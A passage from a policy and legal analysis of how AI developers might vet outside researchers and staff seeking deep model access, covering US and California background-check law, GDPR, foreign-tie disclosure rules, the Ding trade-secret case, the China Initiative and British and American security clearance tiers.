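The penalties are large enough to make companies careful. Section 1786.50 lets each person recover their actual losses or $10,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. If a developer used a faulty form for 40 researchers and each sued individually and won, it would owe at least $400,000 before fees. The $10,000 minimum does not apply to class actions.

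### Does ICRAA stop companies looking for spies?

Lyons asked Congress to override ICRAA so that technology companies could check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence. He told senators that ICRAA "prevents companies from conducting these assessments", because a company should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it describes. For example, if an engineer read in their report that the company knew they received money from a foreign military institute, they might stop using the account that receives it, and perhaps leave with any files they already have.

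But Lyons gives no example of a company that abandoned a check because of ICRAA, and the Act leaves more room than he suggests. Under section 1786.10, a screening firm does not have to name people who spoke to it only for the report, unless the applicant sues. An employer that already suspects wrongdoing can order a report without disclosure or consent. An employer's own staff can also search for foreign affiliations without a screening firm. Section 1786.53 then requires the employer to hand over public records of arrests, convictions, lawsuits, tax liens and judgments, but not notes on co-authors or foreign grants. A small developer may lack the staff or language skills to do this well, and a paid specialist probably counts as a screening firm, so Lyons has a stronger case here.

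Overriding ICRAA alone would not give him the secrecy he wants either, because the FCRA would still require the company to disclose that it might obtain a report and to give the person a copy before rejecting them based on it.

A good reason to keep both laws is that foreign-influence findings are easy to misread. Lyons himself says that researchers recruited through talent programmes often do not know that the sponsor works for the Chinese government. A researcher who accepted a visiting post at what looked like an ordinary university may be the only person who can explain it. If the company rejects them in secret, they can't correct a mistake, and such mistakes would mostly affect people with family or past work in China. The California legislature's stated reasons for ICRAA include accuracy, privacy and warning victims of identity theft. Warning victims matters less here, because an impostor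 would probably have the copy of the report sent to their own address.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes either a narrower override, limited to the procedural rules for defined sensitive AI roles, or leaving the secret findings with the government. The FCRA has a narrow exception that could serve as a model. A US agency may delay showing someone their report during a national security investigation if its head finds in writing that disclosure would, for example, lead to the destruction of evidence. When the investigation ends, the agency must provide the report with classified parts removed. Private employers can't use this exception, and Congress would have good reason to require an outside official's approval before extending it to them. The delay would protect an investigation and still let an innocent person reply eventually.

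### Contractors, visiting academics and evaluators' staff

Most people who seek deep access are not applying for a job, and American law is unsettled on whether the FCRA's employment rules cover people who aren't employees. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *Are You Background Checking Your Contractors?* describes the disagreement. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff interpret "employment purposes" in the Act broadly enough to include some contractors and volunteers. Federal district courts in Iowa, Ohio and Wisconsin have held that the rules protect only employees, while courts in California have leaned towards the FTC's view. The firm advises employers to follow the same steps for everyone.

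ICRAA defines employment purposes in terms of employees, but it is risky for a developer to argue that the Act therefore does not apply to an outside researcher. The Act also limits who may order a report, and the permitted purposes in section 1786.12 are mostly employment, insurance, housing and government licences. If a court found that the researcher was covered but the purpose was not employment, the developer might have had no right to order the report. Treating the researcher like a job applicant requires a few forms and avoids the problem.

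Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is responsible for it and is called the controller. A screening firm that only follows instructions is a processor, with fewer duties. If a developer runs its own checks on a visiting academic, the developer is the controller, even if a university employs the academic. If the university only confirms that she works there, it is responsible for that disclosure.

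This is more complicated when evaluators screen their own staff. If an organisation such as Apollo Research does so and tells a developer only that they passed, the evaluator is the controller of the files. If the developer chooses the searches and sets the pass mark, the two may be joint controllers, as European courts have held that an organisation can be a joint controller without seeing the data. They would then have to agree who answers the employees' requests and complaints.

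Evaluators have a practical reason to pass on only the result of a check. ICRAA requires a company ordering a report to certify its purpose and promise not to use the information for anything else, under the *Obligations Of Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies* in the California Civil Code (2009 text). An evaluator that ordered reports to hire staff could break that promise by forwarding them to developers. But if developers receive only the result, they have to trust the evaluator's judgement about its own employees.

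### A Californian developer and a German researcher

Suppose a developer in San Francisco has a subsidiary in Dublin. A German citizen who lives in Munich and works at a university there asks to fine-tune one of the developer's models through an API, without ever receiving the weights. The developer wants to check her identity, career, criminal record and finances.

The developer should assume that the GDPR applies to its screening of the researcher in Munich. If the Dublin office runs the research programme, the GDPR covers the screening directly. If San Francisco runs it, the position is less certain, because the GDPR applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Ordinary hiring is not a service, but access to a fine-tuning API looks more like one, and logging how she uses the API from Munich is probably monitoring. The developer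 would have to tell her what data it intends to collect, and legitimate interests would be its best legal basis for collecting most of it.

| Check | Main legal difficulty | What the developer would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Passport and selfie | Face matching usually needs explicit consent and a genuine alternative | That she is the person she claims to be |
| Sanctions lists | A duty under American law is not a "legal obligation" under the GDPR, so the developer needs another basis | Whether it may deal with her at all |
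| University post and degrees | Few, if it tells her first | That she holds the job she claims |
| US criminal record | FCRA and ICRAA forms, on the cautious view | Almost nothing, because she has never lived there |
| German criminal record | Article 10 requires a law that authorises the check | Little about minor offences, which her certificate would usually omit |
| Credit history | Necessity is hard to show for API access | Whether she has debts, with no indication that anyone is exploiting them |

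The developer should drop the last three checks because they reveal too little to justify the legal trouble. A German certificate usually leaves out a single fine of up to 90 daily units or a single prison sentence of up to three months, and German law then lets the person say they have no criminal record. If the developer still uses a Californian screening firm, it will need separate disclosure documents for the FCRA and ICRAA. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that an employer broke the FCRA by combining the federal disclosure with state ones.

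Export rules may matter more than any of these searches. Releasing controlled technology to the German researcher would count as an export to Germany. Just Security notes that existing exceptions allow some releases to nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. If she had been a Chinese citizen at the same university, the developer might have needed a licence for the same work.

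If the sanctions search then finds someone on a list with her name and birth year, a member of staff should compare the full date and place of birth before deciding, and ask her about anything that still doesn't fit. If the developer refuses her, it should explain why and let her reply, whether or not a court would apply the FCRA to her case. If it accepts her, it can delete the passport scan and keep the result for as long as she has access.

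Her legal position would change if she moved to San Francisco for a year. If she applied for a job there, the Fair Chance Act would protect her, as would Title VII, which does not cover foreign citizens working abroad. If she came as a visiting academic, still paid by her German university, she might not be covered by either, because both laws apply mainly to employees and applicants. In either case, the developer would learn more by asking who funds her laboratory and where else she holds a post, because none of the searches in the table would reliably show this.

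## Disclosure of foreign ties and conflicts of interest

Usually only the applicant knows about the ties that record searches miss, so it makes sense to ask. An applicant for deep access might list paid and unpaid outside jobs, research funding sources, companies they own or advise, and any contract with a foreign government's talent-recruitment programme. Some organisations also ask about relatives and business partners in other countries.

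Reviewers then check the answers against other sources. Published papers usually name the author's universities and the funders, patents name the owner of the invention, and company registers list directors. Caltech's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation for Fundamental Research* (2026) describes such a review, in which the university examines a researcher's past publications and patents.

A truthful answer may reveal a conflict of interest, such as shares in a rival developer, or a conflict of commitment, where a researcher has promised the same working hours to two employers. The developer can then limit the access or ask the researcher to give up the conflicting interest or post. A false answer is reason enough for refusal. The developer doesn't need to prove that the applicant meant to steal anything, only that they knew about a post and denied having it. But a lie can look the same as an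 oversight on a form, and American prosecutors have sometimes failed to prove that an omission was deliberate.

### What American research funders ask

The agencies that fund American research have the most developed disclosure system. In January 2021 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which required them to set rules on what researchers must disclose. It also required them to set consequences for violations and share information about violators, according to *Summary of NSTC Guidance for Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum 33*, written for COGR, an association of research universities. The Biden administration endorsed the memorandum and issued detailed guidance a year later.

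The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars senior researchers on federally funded projects from belonging to a malign foreign talent recruitment programme. They must certify that they don't belong to one when they apply and every year for the life of the award, according to the University of Louisville's *Federal Agency Guidance*.

A programme is "malign" under the Act if it meets two conditions. It must offer money or other benefits in return for certain acts, such as transferring research results without permission or hiding the arrangement from an American employer. Its sponsor must also be a country of concern (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran) or an organisation or programme on certain US government lists. A contract with a Chinese ministry that pays a researcher to pass on unpublished data would meet this definition, but a guest lecture in Shanghai on ordinary academic terms would not.

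Each agency also reviews the risk in its own way. The table combines summaries that three universities wrote for their researchers. Vanderbilt University's *How Sponsors Categorize Risk* covers the National Science Foundation (NSF), the University of Maryland, Baltimore's summary covers the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and Michigan State University's covers the Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War.

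| Funder | What reviewers look for | How far back they look |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | Current posts with, or support from, restricted organisations, including malign talent programmes; undisclosed posts, activities or funding; possible national security uses of the research | Disclosures since January 2022 |
| NIH | Membership of a malign talent programme; incomplete disclosure of other foreign talent programmes or of funding | Five years before the application |
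| Department of Defense | Talent programmes; money from countries of concern; certain foreign patent applications; affiliations with listed organisations | Five years for funding |

NSF and NIH treat non-disclosure as a risk factor in its own right, while the Pentagon puts more weight on the ties themselves. According to Northwestern University's *Department of War issues updated risk matrix for fundamental research*, Pentagon reviewers have had three possible findings since March 2026: the tie rules the researcher out, the university must reduce the risk, or no action is needed. Members of malign programmes are ineligible. If a researcher received funding from a country of concern in the past five years, the university must reduce the risk, so someone who held a Chinese grant in 2023 can still take part with safeguards. Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision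 matrix* adds that the department has introduced annual spot checks on some awards, which should help verify researchers' answers.

AI developers could ask the same questions, but they would have less power to enforce honest answers. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about something important is a crime, whereas a developer that discovers a lie can refuse access, end a contract or perhaps sue. An annual declaration may be frequent enough under these Pentagon rules, because they concern fundamental research, most of which scientists intend to publish. But a researcher with a model's weights could copy them in an afternoon, so a developer would need to ask before it grants access and require researchers to report any new post or funding within days.

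### Britain's Trusted Research guidance

Britain leaves more to institutions. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of the security service MI5, publishes Trusted Research guidance to help universities judge who their partners are and how those partners might use the work. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, requires academics to review and implement this guidance as a condition of funding. ARIA's *Secure Innovation & Trusted Research Guidance* also strongly advises the companies it funds to screen prospective employees and to check investors, suppliers and partners.

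British universities have no equivalent of the American certificate on talent programmes, and the guidance does not name a fixed group of hostile countries. But Britain requires researchers of many nationalities to get a government certificate before they work in some sensitive subjects.

The British approach involves fewer forms, so an honest person has fewer chances to make a mistake, but two universities may reach different conclusions about the same researcher. A developer relying on a British university's review would have to ask what the university had checked, because a university could follow the guidance without asking an academic about a second salary.

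### Technology control plans and "substantive contacts"

Companies that handle sensitive technology have to consider employees' citizenship as well as their private ties, because showing controlled technology to a foreign employee counts as an export, even inside the United States. Defence contractors and chip makers manage this with a technology control plan, a written set of rules about who may see what. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks for six elements in these plans: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

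An AI developer would have to adapt the information-security part. An aerospace company can log who opened a drawing, but a language model might answer a question with controlled information that no one had stored in a file. Just Security therefore recommends logging staff prompts to internal models and the models' replies.

For personnel screening, the article takes a test from section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on military exports. The section covers foreign companies that have permission to receive American defence technology and employ people of other nationalities. Nationality alone does not disqualify an employee. The company can rely on a security clearance from its own government or screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with countries that the United States restricts, such as China. These contacts include regular travel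 there, continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. An employee who has them is presumed to pose a risk of diverting the technology, unless the State Department decides otherwise.

Just Security would scale this test to the harm a person could do. Most employees of an AI company would need only an immigration status check and a sanctions list check. Those who query unreleased models or run tests for weapons-related abilities would also have their contacts reviewed. The few who could move weights or disable safeguards would face something closer to a government clearance, which covers foreign influence among other topics.

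The test is fairer than a ban by nationality, but part of it depends heavily on where someone's family lives. A researcher from Chengdu who phones her parents every week and visits each summer has regular travel and continuing contact with Chinese nationals. A colleague from Ohio who secretly consults for a company in Shenzhen over video calls may have no travel to report. If the reviewer gives family and business contact the same weight, the researcher from Chengdu will look like the greater risk. Paid work and financial obligations are stronger evidence of a conflict of interest than family ties, although a government can also put pressure on relatives.

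Screening cannot resolve every case. If a Chinese citizen needs a licence, the employer must apply for that person individually and keep them away from the controlled work until the government decides. ITAR licences are even harder to get, because US policy is to deny them to Chinese nationals. Just Security suggests keeping such researchers out of projects designed to produce weapons-related answers and letting them use the models for other work.

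### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented and identifies the letter as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a named company that it needs a licence.

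Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, Americans included. Its foreign staff also lost access. On 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation, the Commerce Department withdrew the controls and Anthropic began to restore the service. Mayer Brown reports that the department had also authorised release to specific trusted partners.

Better citizenship records would have let Anthropic keep some people working. An identity check would show the citizenship of a few dozen outside evaluators, but a company with a huge number of ordinary customers would need passports from all of them. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards that might let users find software vulnerabilities. An American could have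 used the same method, so nationality was probably the wrong thing to check.

A nationality rule can also miss the people security officials worry about most. The ordinary export rules do not count permanent residents (green card holders) as foreign persons. Ding, the former Google engineer, was a Chinese citizen but had become a permanent resident in 2021, the year before he began copying files. Anthropic described the June order as broader, covering every foreign national, but the government did not publish it.

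### What disclosure would have caught in the Ding case

Ding's trial produced an unusually full record of how someone concealed outside ties from an AI company. Of the fourteen convictions that Lyons mentioned to senators, only the seven for stealing trade secrets remain. In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the other seven, for economic espionage, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing.

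The table compares his outside ties with what an honest declaration would have included at the time. The dates come from the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) and The Wire China's trial report.

| When | What Ding did | What an honest declaration would have contained |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Started at Google | No known conflict |
| August 2020 to early 2022 | Talked to a recruiter in China, who put him in touch with six companies | Nothing, unless Google asked about job applications |
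| May and June 2022 | Uploaded the first files on 21 May; received an offer to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, in June | A job offer, after the first uploads |
| December 2022 to April 2023 | Met investors on Rongshu's behalf while still at Google | A second job at a Chinese technology company |
| May 2023 | Applied to a Beijing start-up programme as head of his own company, Zhisuan | A company of his own |
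| November 2023 | Sold 7% of Zhisuan to an investor and presented it on stage in Beijing | Chinese investors in his company |
| December 2023 | Applied to a talent programme in Shanghai | The talent-programme application |

A declaration when Google hired him would have revealed nothing, and neither would a record search. A question about talent programmes would not have helped either, because he applied to one more than a year after he began taking files. A rule requiring him to report job offers promptly might have helped in June 2022. But according to The Wire China, he had uploaded nearly 600 of the roughly 1,200 documents in the case by the end of that summer, so the rule might have protected only about half of them even if he had reported honestly.

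But Ding was not honest. His employment agreement already barred outside work directly related to Google's business, and prosecutors said he never told Google about either company. On 8 December 2023, a Google investigator who had noticed a recent batch of uploads asked him on a video call whether he had another job. Ding said no and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case.

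This was the best chance to check his answer against other sources. Two weeks earlier, MiraclePlus, which had invested in Zhisuan, had published a biography describing him as Zhisuan's founder. A search for his name in Chinese might have found it, and the lie would have justified suspending his access while Google investigated further. Three weeks later somebody outside Google told the company about the presentation, and its security team cut off his access within an hour.

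Google's monitoring did not make up for the lack of a search. Ding pasted confidential documents into a notes application, which removed the labels that Google's software looked for, and then uploaded them as PDFs. He also left his badge with an intern, who swiped it to make it look as if he was in the office while he was in China. Google had his badge records and his laptop's network address but did not connect them.

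The case is weaker evidence for asking specifically about foreign governments. Judge Chhabria found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The evidence merely suggested that by the autumn of 2023 Ding hoped to make money from the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Ding was an employee with a competing business, so a question about second jobs and companies in any country would have covered him. It would also have covered an engineer secretly starting a rival firm in Texas.

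### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft, but many of its cases were about academics leaving Chinese posts or grants off disclosure forms. The Biden administration ended the initiative in 2022.

The department never published a full list of the cases, so the journalists Guo, Aloe and Hao built a database. In *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (2021), they counted 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers trade-secret theft. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants by then. Many cases were still open and some of the accused were in China, beyond the reach of American courts, so the conviction figure doesn't show how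 many prosecutions failed.

The cases against academics are a clearer test of disclosure, because the alleged offence was usually a failure to disclose. Prosecutors charged Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, with hiding a post at a Beijing university from NASA, which may not fund joint work with Chinese institutions. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu on every charge. According to the American Institute of Physics, the judge found that no reasonable reading of the evidence proved Hu had knowingly broken the disclosure rules or meant to violate NASA's restrictions.

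In 2022 a jury convicted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, over an undisclosed position in China. The trial judge overturned three of the four convictions, and an appeals court overturned the last in 2024 because prosecutors had not shown that his omission could have affected any funding decision. In 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying to federal investigators about his part in China's Thousand Talents programme and of failing to report income from China on his tax returns. Denying a tie when investigators ask about it is much stronger evidence of concealment than leaving it off a form.

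Two surveys tried to measure the effect on scientists who faced no charges. Lee and Li (2021) conducted one of them, *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent*, with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. In the summer of 2021, 1,949 scientists at 83 American research universities responded. About 51% of the scientists of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, against 12% of the others. About 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them, against 9%.

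For *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 faculty members of Chinese origin between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers in the United States and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had previously won federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more.

In both surveys, people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages could be too high. Lee and Li's comparison group helps, because this bias would have to be much stronger among Chinese-descent scientists to explain a gap of almost 40 percentage points. Xie and colleagues had no such group. Neither survey can separate the effects of the Initiative from those of the hostility that many Asian Americans met during the pandemic, and respondents who thought about leaving may not leave. The grant figure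 is still worrying for AI developers, because a researcher who stays away from federal money to avoid the paperwork could also stay away from an access programme that asks similar questions.

### Security and discrimination

The argument for asking about foreign ties starts from real thefts. Besides Ding, Chenguang Gong, an engineer and dual citizen of the United States and China, pleaded guilty in July 2025 to stealing trade secrets and was later sentenced to 46 months in prison. The US Department of Justice says he transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company near Los Angeles and that the stolen technology included sensors for detecting missile launches. Prosecutors in Ding's case argued that Chinese talent programmes reward people abroad for sending their research to China. A few questions on a form are a small burden compared with losses like these.

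Disclosure forms seem more useful for deciding who gets access than for prosecuting theft. Neither man's conviction depended on an undisclosed tie. Both took files, which leaves traces that a company can look for whatever the person's background. Critics can also object that a thief will lie on the form, so the people who report their ties will mostly be those with nothing to hide. But Google did not need proof of theft to suspend Ding in December 2023. It needed only a reason to distrust him, and a provably false answer would have given it one.

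The argument from discrimination is that the same questions burden some researchers more than others. More than a third of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree in China, and they are more likely than American graduates to have an old grant, a co-author or a parent there. Officials may also judge the same facts differently depending on the country. Judge Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still allowed the case to go to trial, and later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

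Defenders of disclosure answer that a developer can ask everyone the same questions and judge people on what they do. That only works if the reviewer also treats the answers alike. A form that covers every country but triggers a review only for China, Russia, North Korea and Iran will still mostly select Chinese researchers, because few AI researchers have links to the other three. The Chinese state's recruitment efforts justify some difference in treatment, such as a closer look at a current contract with a Chinese institute, but hardly a closer look at a ten-year-old degree from Tsinghua University.

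A developer could avoid much of the unfairness by asking about current jobs, companies, funding and contracts in any country, but not about relatives or friendships. These questions would have covered both of Ding's companies. They would also reveal conflicts unrelated to foreign governments, such as an evaluator who advises a competitor or owns shares in the developer whose model they are testing. Relatives may still matter for the few people who could steal the weights of a very dangerous model, because a government can threaten those relatives, but a private company has no good way to assess that risk.

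The other safeguard is to talk to applicants before refusing them. Suppose an applicant leaves out a visiting post in Hangzhou that appears under her name on a 2024 paper. The reviewer could show her the paper and ask about it. She might say that she had forgotten the post and that it lasted three weeks, which the university could confirm. If she denies holding it and the university's records show a salary, the developer can refuse her for lying without deciding whether she is a spy.

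## Government clearance levels as a model for tiers of access

Someone who reads log-probabilities through an API can do far less harm than someone who receives a model's weights, so a developer needs a rule for how closely to examine each applicant. For decades, governments have graded posts by the damage their holders could do and investigated applicants as thoroughly as the grade requires. The graded checks that Just Security recommends for AI companies follow the same rule.

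### Britain's four main levels

Britain grades information by the harm a leak would do. According to the Institute for Government's *Government security vetting*, a leak of OFFICIAL information would do no more than moderate damage. A leak of SECRET information could threaten someone's life or harm the country's security, and a TOP SECRET leak could cause loss of life or exceptionally grave damage to British forces. The department responsible for a post decides what level of vetting it requires, and UK Security Vetting (UKSV), part of the Cabinet Office, provides the checks.

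The lowest level, the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), covers everyone with access to government assets, including contractors. The UK government's *National security vetting* (2024) describes it as pre-employment screening, not a formal clearance. The employer confirms the person's identity, right to work and employment history, and checks for unspent convictions. A private company could carry out almost all of these checks.

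The Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) is the first of the four levels to draw on records that only the state holds. The applicant fills in a security questionnaire, and officials search MI5's records and all convictions, including spent ones. CTC is for people who work close to public figures at risk of attack, handle information useful to terrorists, or enter certain sites without an escort.

The Security Check (SC) adds a search of the applicant's credit history. Officials interview the applicant only in exceptional cases, such as when a concern remains unresolved. SC permits regular, unsupervised access to SECRET material and occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET material.

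Developed Vetting (DV), which permits regular, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET material, is far more intrusive. An investigating officer interviews the applicant in detail and then talks to people who know them. The interviews can cover relationships and drug use. Officials also review the income, spending, assets and debts of the applicant and any partner.

SC and DV also apply to people who never handle such documents but could "directly or indirectly bring about the same degree of damage". An engineer who maintains a secret network might be one. This makes the British system easier to adapt to AI than one based only on documents, because much of what a researcher could do to a model doesn't involve documents.

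All these checks rely on records of a person's past. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2017) gives a range of three to ten years' residence in Britain, depending on the clearance level. A shorter stay does not automatically rule someone out, but officials can find little about a researcher who arrived 18 months ago.

### American tiers and the thirteen guidelines

American agencies grade posts on two scales in a process called position designation. The risk scale, from low to high, measures possible harm to the public or to the government's work. The sensitivity scale measures possible harm to national security. Someone in a noncritical-sensitive post could do significant or serious damage, and someone in a critical-sensitive post could do exceptionally grave damage. Above these are special-sensitive posts, defined in the regulations by the potential for "inestimable"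 damage.

The two grades determine which of five investigation tiers the applicant goes through. Tier 3 leads to a Secret clearance and Tier 5 to Top Secret. Tiers 2 and 4 cover "public trust" posts, which involve responsibilities such as paying benefits but no access to classified information.

Applicants for Tiers 3 and 5 complete Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire of more than a hundred pages. They list their homes and jobs over the past ten years, their relatives, their foreign travel and their close foreign contacts. They also answer questions about arrests, debts, drug use and mental health. Investigators check the answers against records. For Tier 5, they also interview the applicant, former colleagues, neighbours and references.

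An adjudicator then weighs the findings under Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), which has applied across the US government since 2017. It contains thirteen guidelines, each listing facts that count against an applicant and facts that can outweigh them. The table groups the guidelines, with an assessment of how useful each group would be to an AI developer.

| SEAD-4 guidelines | What adjudicators worry about | Use to a private developer |
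|---|---|---|
| Allegiance to the United States; foreign influence; foreign preference | Loyalty to another country, or pressure from one | Some: foreign contracts and funding are fair questions, but political loyalty is a legally risky one |
| Financial considerations | Debts that tempt people, or wealth they cannot explain | Little, except for people who could take the weights |
| Sexual behaviour; alcohol consumption; drug involvement; psychological conditions | Poor judgement, or a secret that invites blackmail | Very little, and the law restricts questions about health |
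| Criminal conduct; personal conduct | Law-breaking, and dishonesty during the investigation | Some: a proven lie is useful evidence |
| Handling protected information; use of information technology | Past carelessness or rule-breaking with secrets or computers | High, because this is closest to the actual risk |
| Outside activities | Work that conflicts with the person's duties | High, as Ding's two companies showed |

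An applicant's close contact with relatives abroad, such as parents in Chengdu, counts against her under the foreign influence guideline if it creates a heightened risk of pressure. Deep and long-standing ties to the United States can outweigh it. The adjudicator must consider her whole life, including how she has behaved and how recently, and must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security. Resolving doubt this way makes sense for someone who will receive model weights but is harsh for someone using an API.

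Britain has no equivalent set of published conditions. According to the Institute for Government, British vetting has no set criteria for passing or failing, and the assessor weighs everything, including how open the applicant has been, in light of the post.

### Continuous vetting and the state of American reform

Until recently, American officials reinvestigated clearance holders every five to ten years. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform programme that began in 2018, replaces these reinvestigations with continuous vetting. Automated systems check criminal, terrorism, credit, travel and other records, and an investigator follows up any alert that looks serious.

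The government's main investigating agency stopped offering the old reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform. Staff in national security posts are already under continuous vetting, but only 54% of those in public trust posts are. The government aims to enrol everyone by September 2028.

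The five tiers are also being reduced to three. Tiers 2 and 3 will merge into a moderate tier and Tiers 4 and 5 into a high one, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* (2026), a trade article. In April 2026 the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under the new standards, and the other investigating agencies have until September 2027 to switch. A new Personnel Vetting Questionnaire will replace the SF-86, but agencies had collected only about 300 by the summer, so most applicants still face the old forms and tiers. The council rated its own progress on managing risk as "poor", mainly because improvements to continuous vetting are late.

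This table compares the two countries' systems. The rows do not correspond exactly, but SC is roughly comparable to Tier 3 and DV to Tier 5.

| Level | What officials examine | What it can open | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: BPSS | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | OFFICIAL information; supervised SECRET access in exceptional cases | No fixed national review |
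| UK: CTC | BPSS checks, security questionnaire, all convictions, MI5 records | Posts near people or places at risk from terrorists | Within 10 years |
| UK: SC | CTC checks, plus credit history | Regular SECRET access; occasional supervised TOP SECRET access | Within 10 years |
| UK: DV | SC checks, plus full financial review and interviews with the applicant and referees | Regular TOP SECRET access | Within 7 years |
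| US: Tier 1 (becoming Low) | Basic record checks | Low-risk posts | Continuous vetting due by September 2027 |
| US: Tiers 2 and 4 (becoming Moderate and High) | Wider record checks, with more interviews in Tier 4 | Public trust posts | Continuous vetting, partly in place |
| US: Tier 3 (becoming Moderate) | SF-86, criminal, credit and employment records | Confidential and Secret information | Continuous vetting |
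| US: Tier 5 (becoming High) | SF-86, wider records, interviews with the applicant and people who know them | Top Secret information and special programmes | Continuous vetting |

### Need-to-know, sponsorship and facility clearance

A clearance alone does not entitle anyone to read classified information. RAND, an American research organisation, lists three conditions for access in the United States: the person must be eligible, an agency must grant the clearance, and the person must need the information for their work. Developers could adopt the last condition, known as need-to-know, immediately. An evaluator who tests whether a model can help with cyberattacks may need a version with fewer safeguards, but even a thoroughly vetted evaluator does not need the model's training data for this.

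The rule works only if somebody enforces it. Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, held a Top Secret clearance and posted classified documents to an online chat group. Supervisors had caught him taking notes on intelligence unrelated to his job and told him to stop, but he kept his access. In November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. An AI developer could enforce the rule in software by limiting each researcher's account to the models and tools their project requires.

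Sponsorship is harder to adapt. A person can get a government clearance only if an agency sponsors them for work that requires one, and independent interpretability researchers usually have no such sponsor. If developers required a clearance for deep access, the government's choice of staff and contractors would largely determine who could study the models. That could exclude some of the government's critics, whose evaluations are valuable partly because they are independent.

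American clearances also generally go only to US citizens, with limited exceptions for people with rare skills. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Many of them may now be citizens, so a clearance requirement would exclude fewer than 70%, but probably still a large share.

Governments vet organisations as well as people. An American company needs a facility clearance before it can do classified work. An agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company, and its senior managers must hold clearances. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) examines whether foreign owners, lenders or directors could influence the company. The company must also run an insider-threat programme and report suspicious behaviour by its staff.

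Britain has its own Facility Security Clearance for companies, and the time limits on individual clearances show that officials value an employer's oversight. A Security Check (SC) clearance normally lasts up to ten years, but only seven for a contractor whose company lacks the facility clearance. For a Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC), the limit falls from ten years to five.

AI developers could copy much of this. Before giving an evaluation organisation's staff deep access, a developer could check who owns and funds the organisation, how it protects its computers and how quickly it closes accounts when people leave. These checks would suit METR or Apollo Research better than a large university, where a laboratory's security may depend on one professor. A small evaluator might struggle to pay for a dedicated security officer, so a developer that demanded one would favour bigger organisations.

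### Most weights are commercial secrets

American officials can classify only information that the government owns, produced or controls, with an exception for nuclear weapons data. The weights of a commercial model normally belong to the company that trained it, so they are a trade secret, even if a stolen copy could do as much damage as a stolen military plan. But people who work with a model that an agency has fine-tuned on classified documents would need clearances.

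Someone who gives classified defence documents to a foreign government can face charges under the Espionage Act. But if a researcher copies a company's model weights, prosecutors may have to prove that the weights were a trade secret, which includes showing that the company took reasonable steps to protect them.

The British government vets people in private jobs that involve no state secrets. Airport staff who enter the secure area without an escort need an Accreditation Check, which covers identity, unspent convictions, and at least five years of employment and education, and includes a search of government records. The check lasts up to five years if the sponsoring organisation keeps supplying the required data, but 12 months otherwise.

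This is a closer precedent for access to weights than SC or DV. Parliament could let developers request a similar check on the few people who could copy a dangerous model, without treating the model as a state secret. But government records might contain nothing about the people likely to steal a model, because this kind of theft is new.

### Two spies who held clearances

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, more than 20 years after he joined the agency. He received over $2 million, and in 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house although his salary was less than $70,000. He told colleagues that the money came from his wife's family in Colombia. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994.

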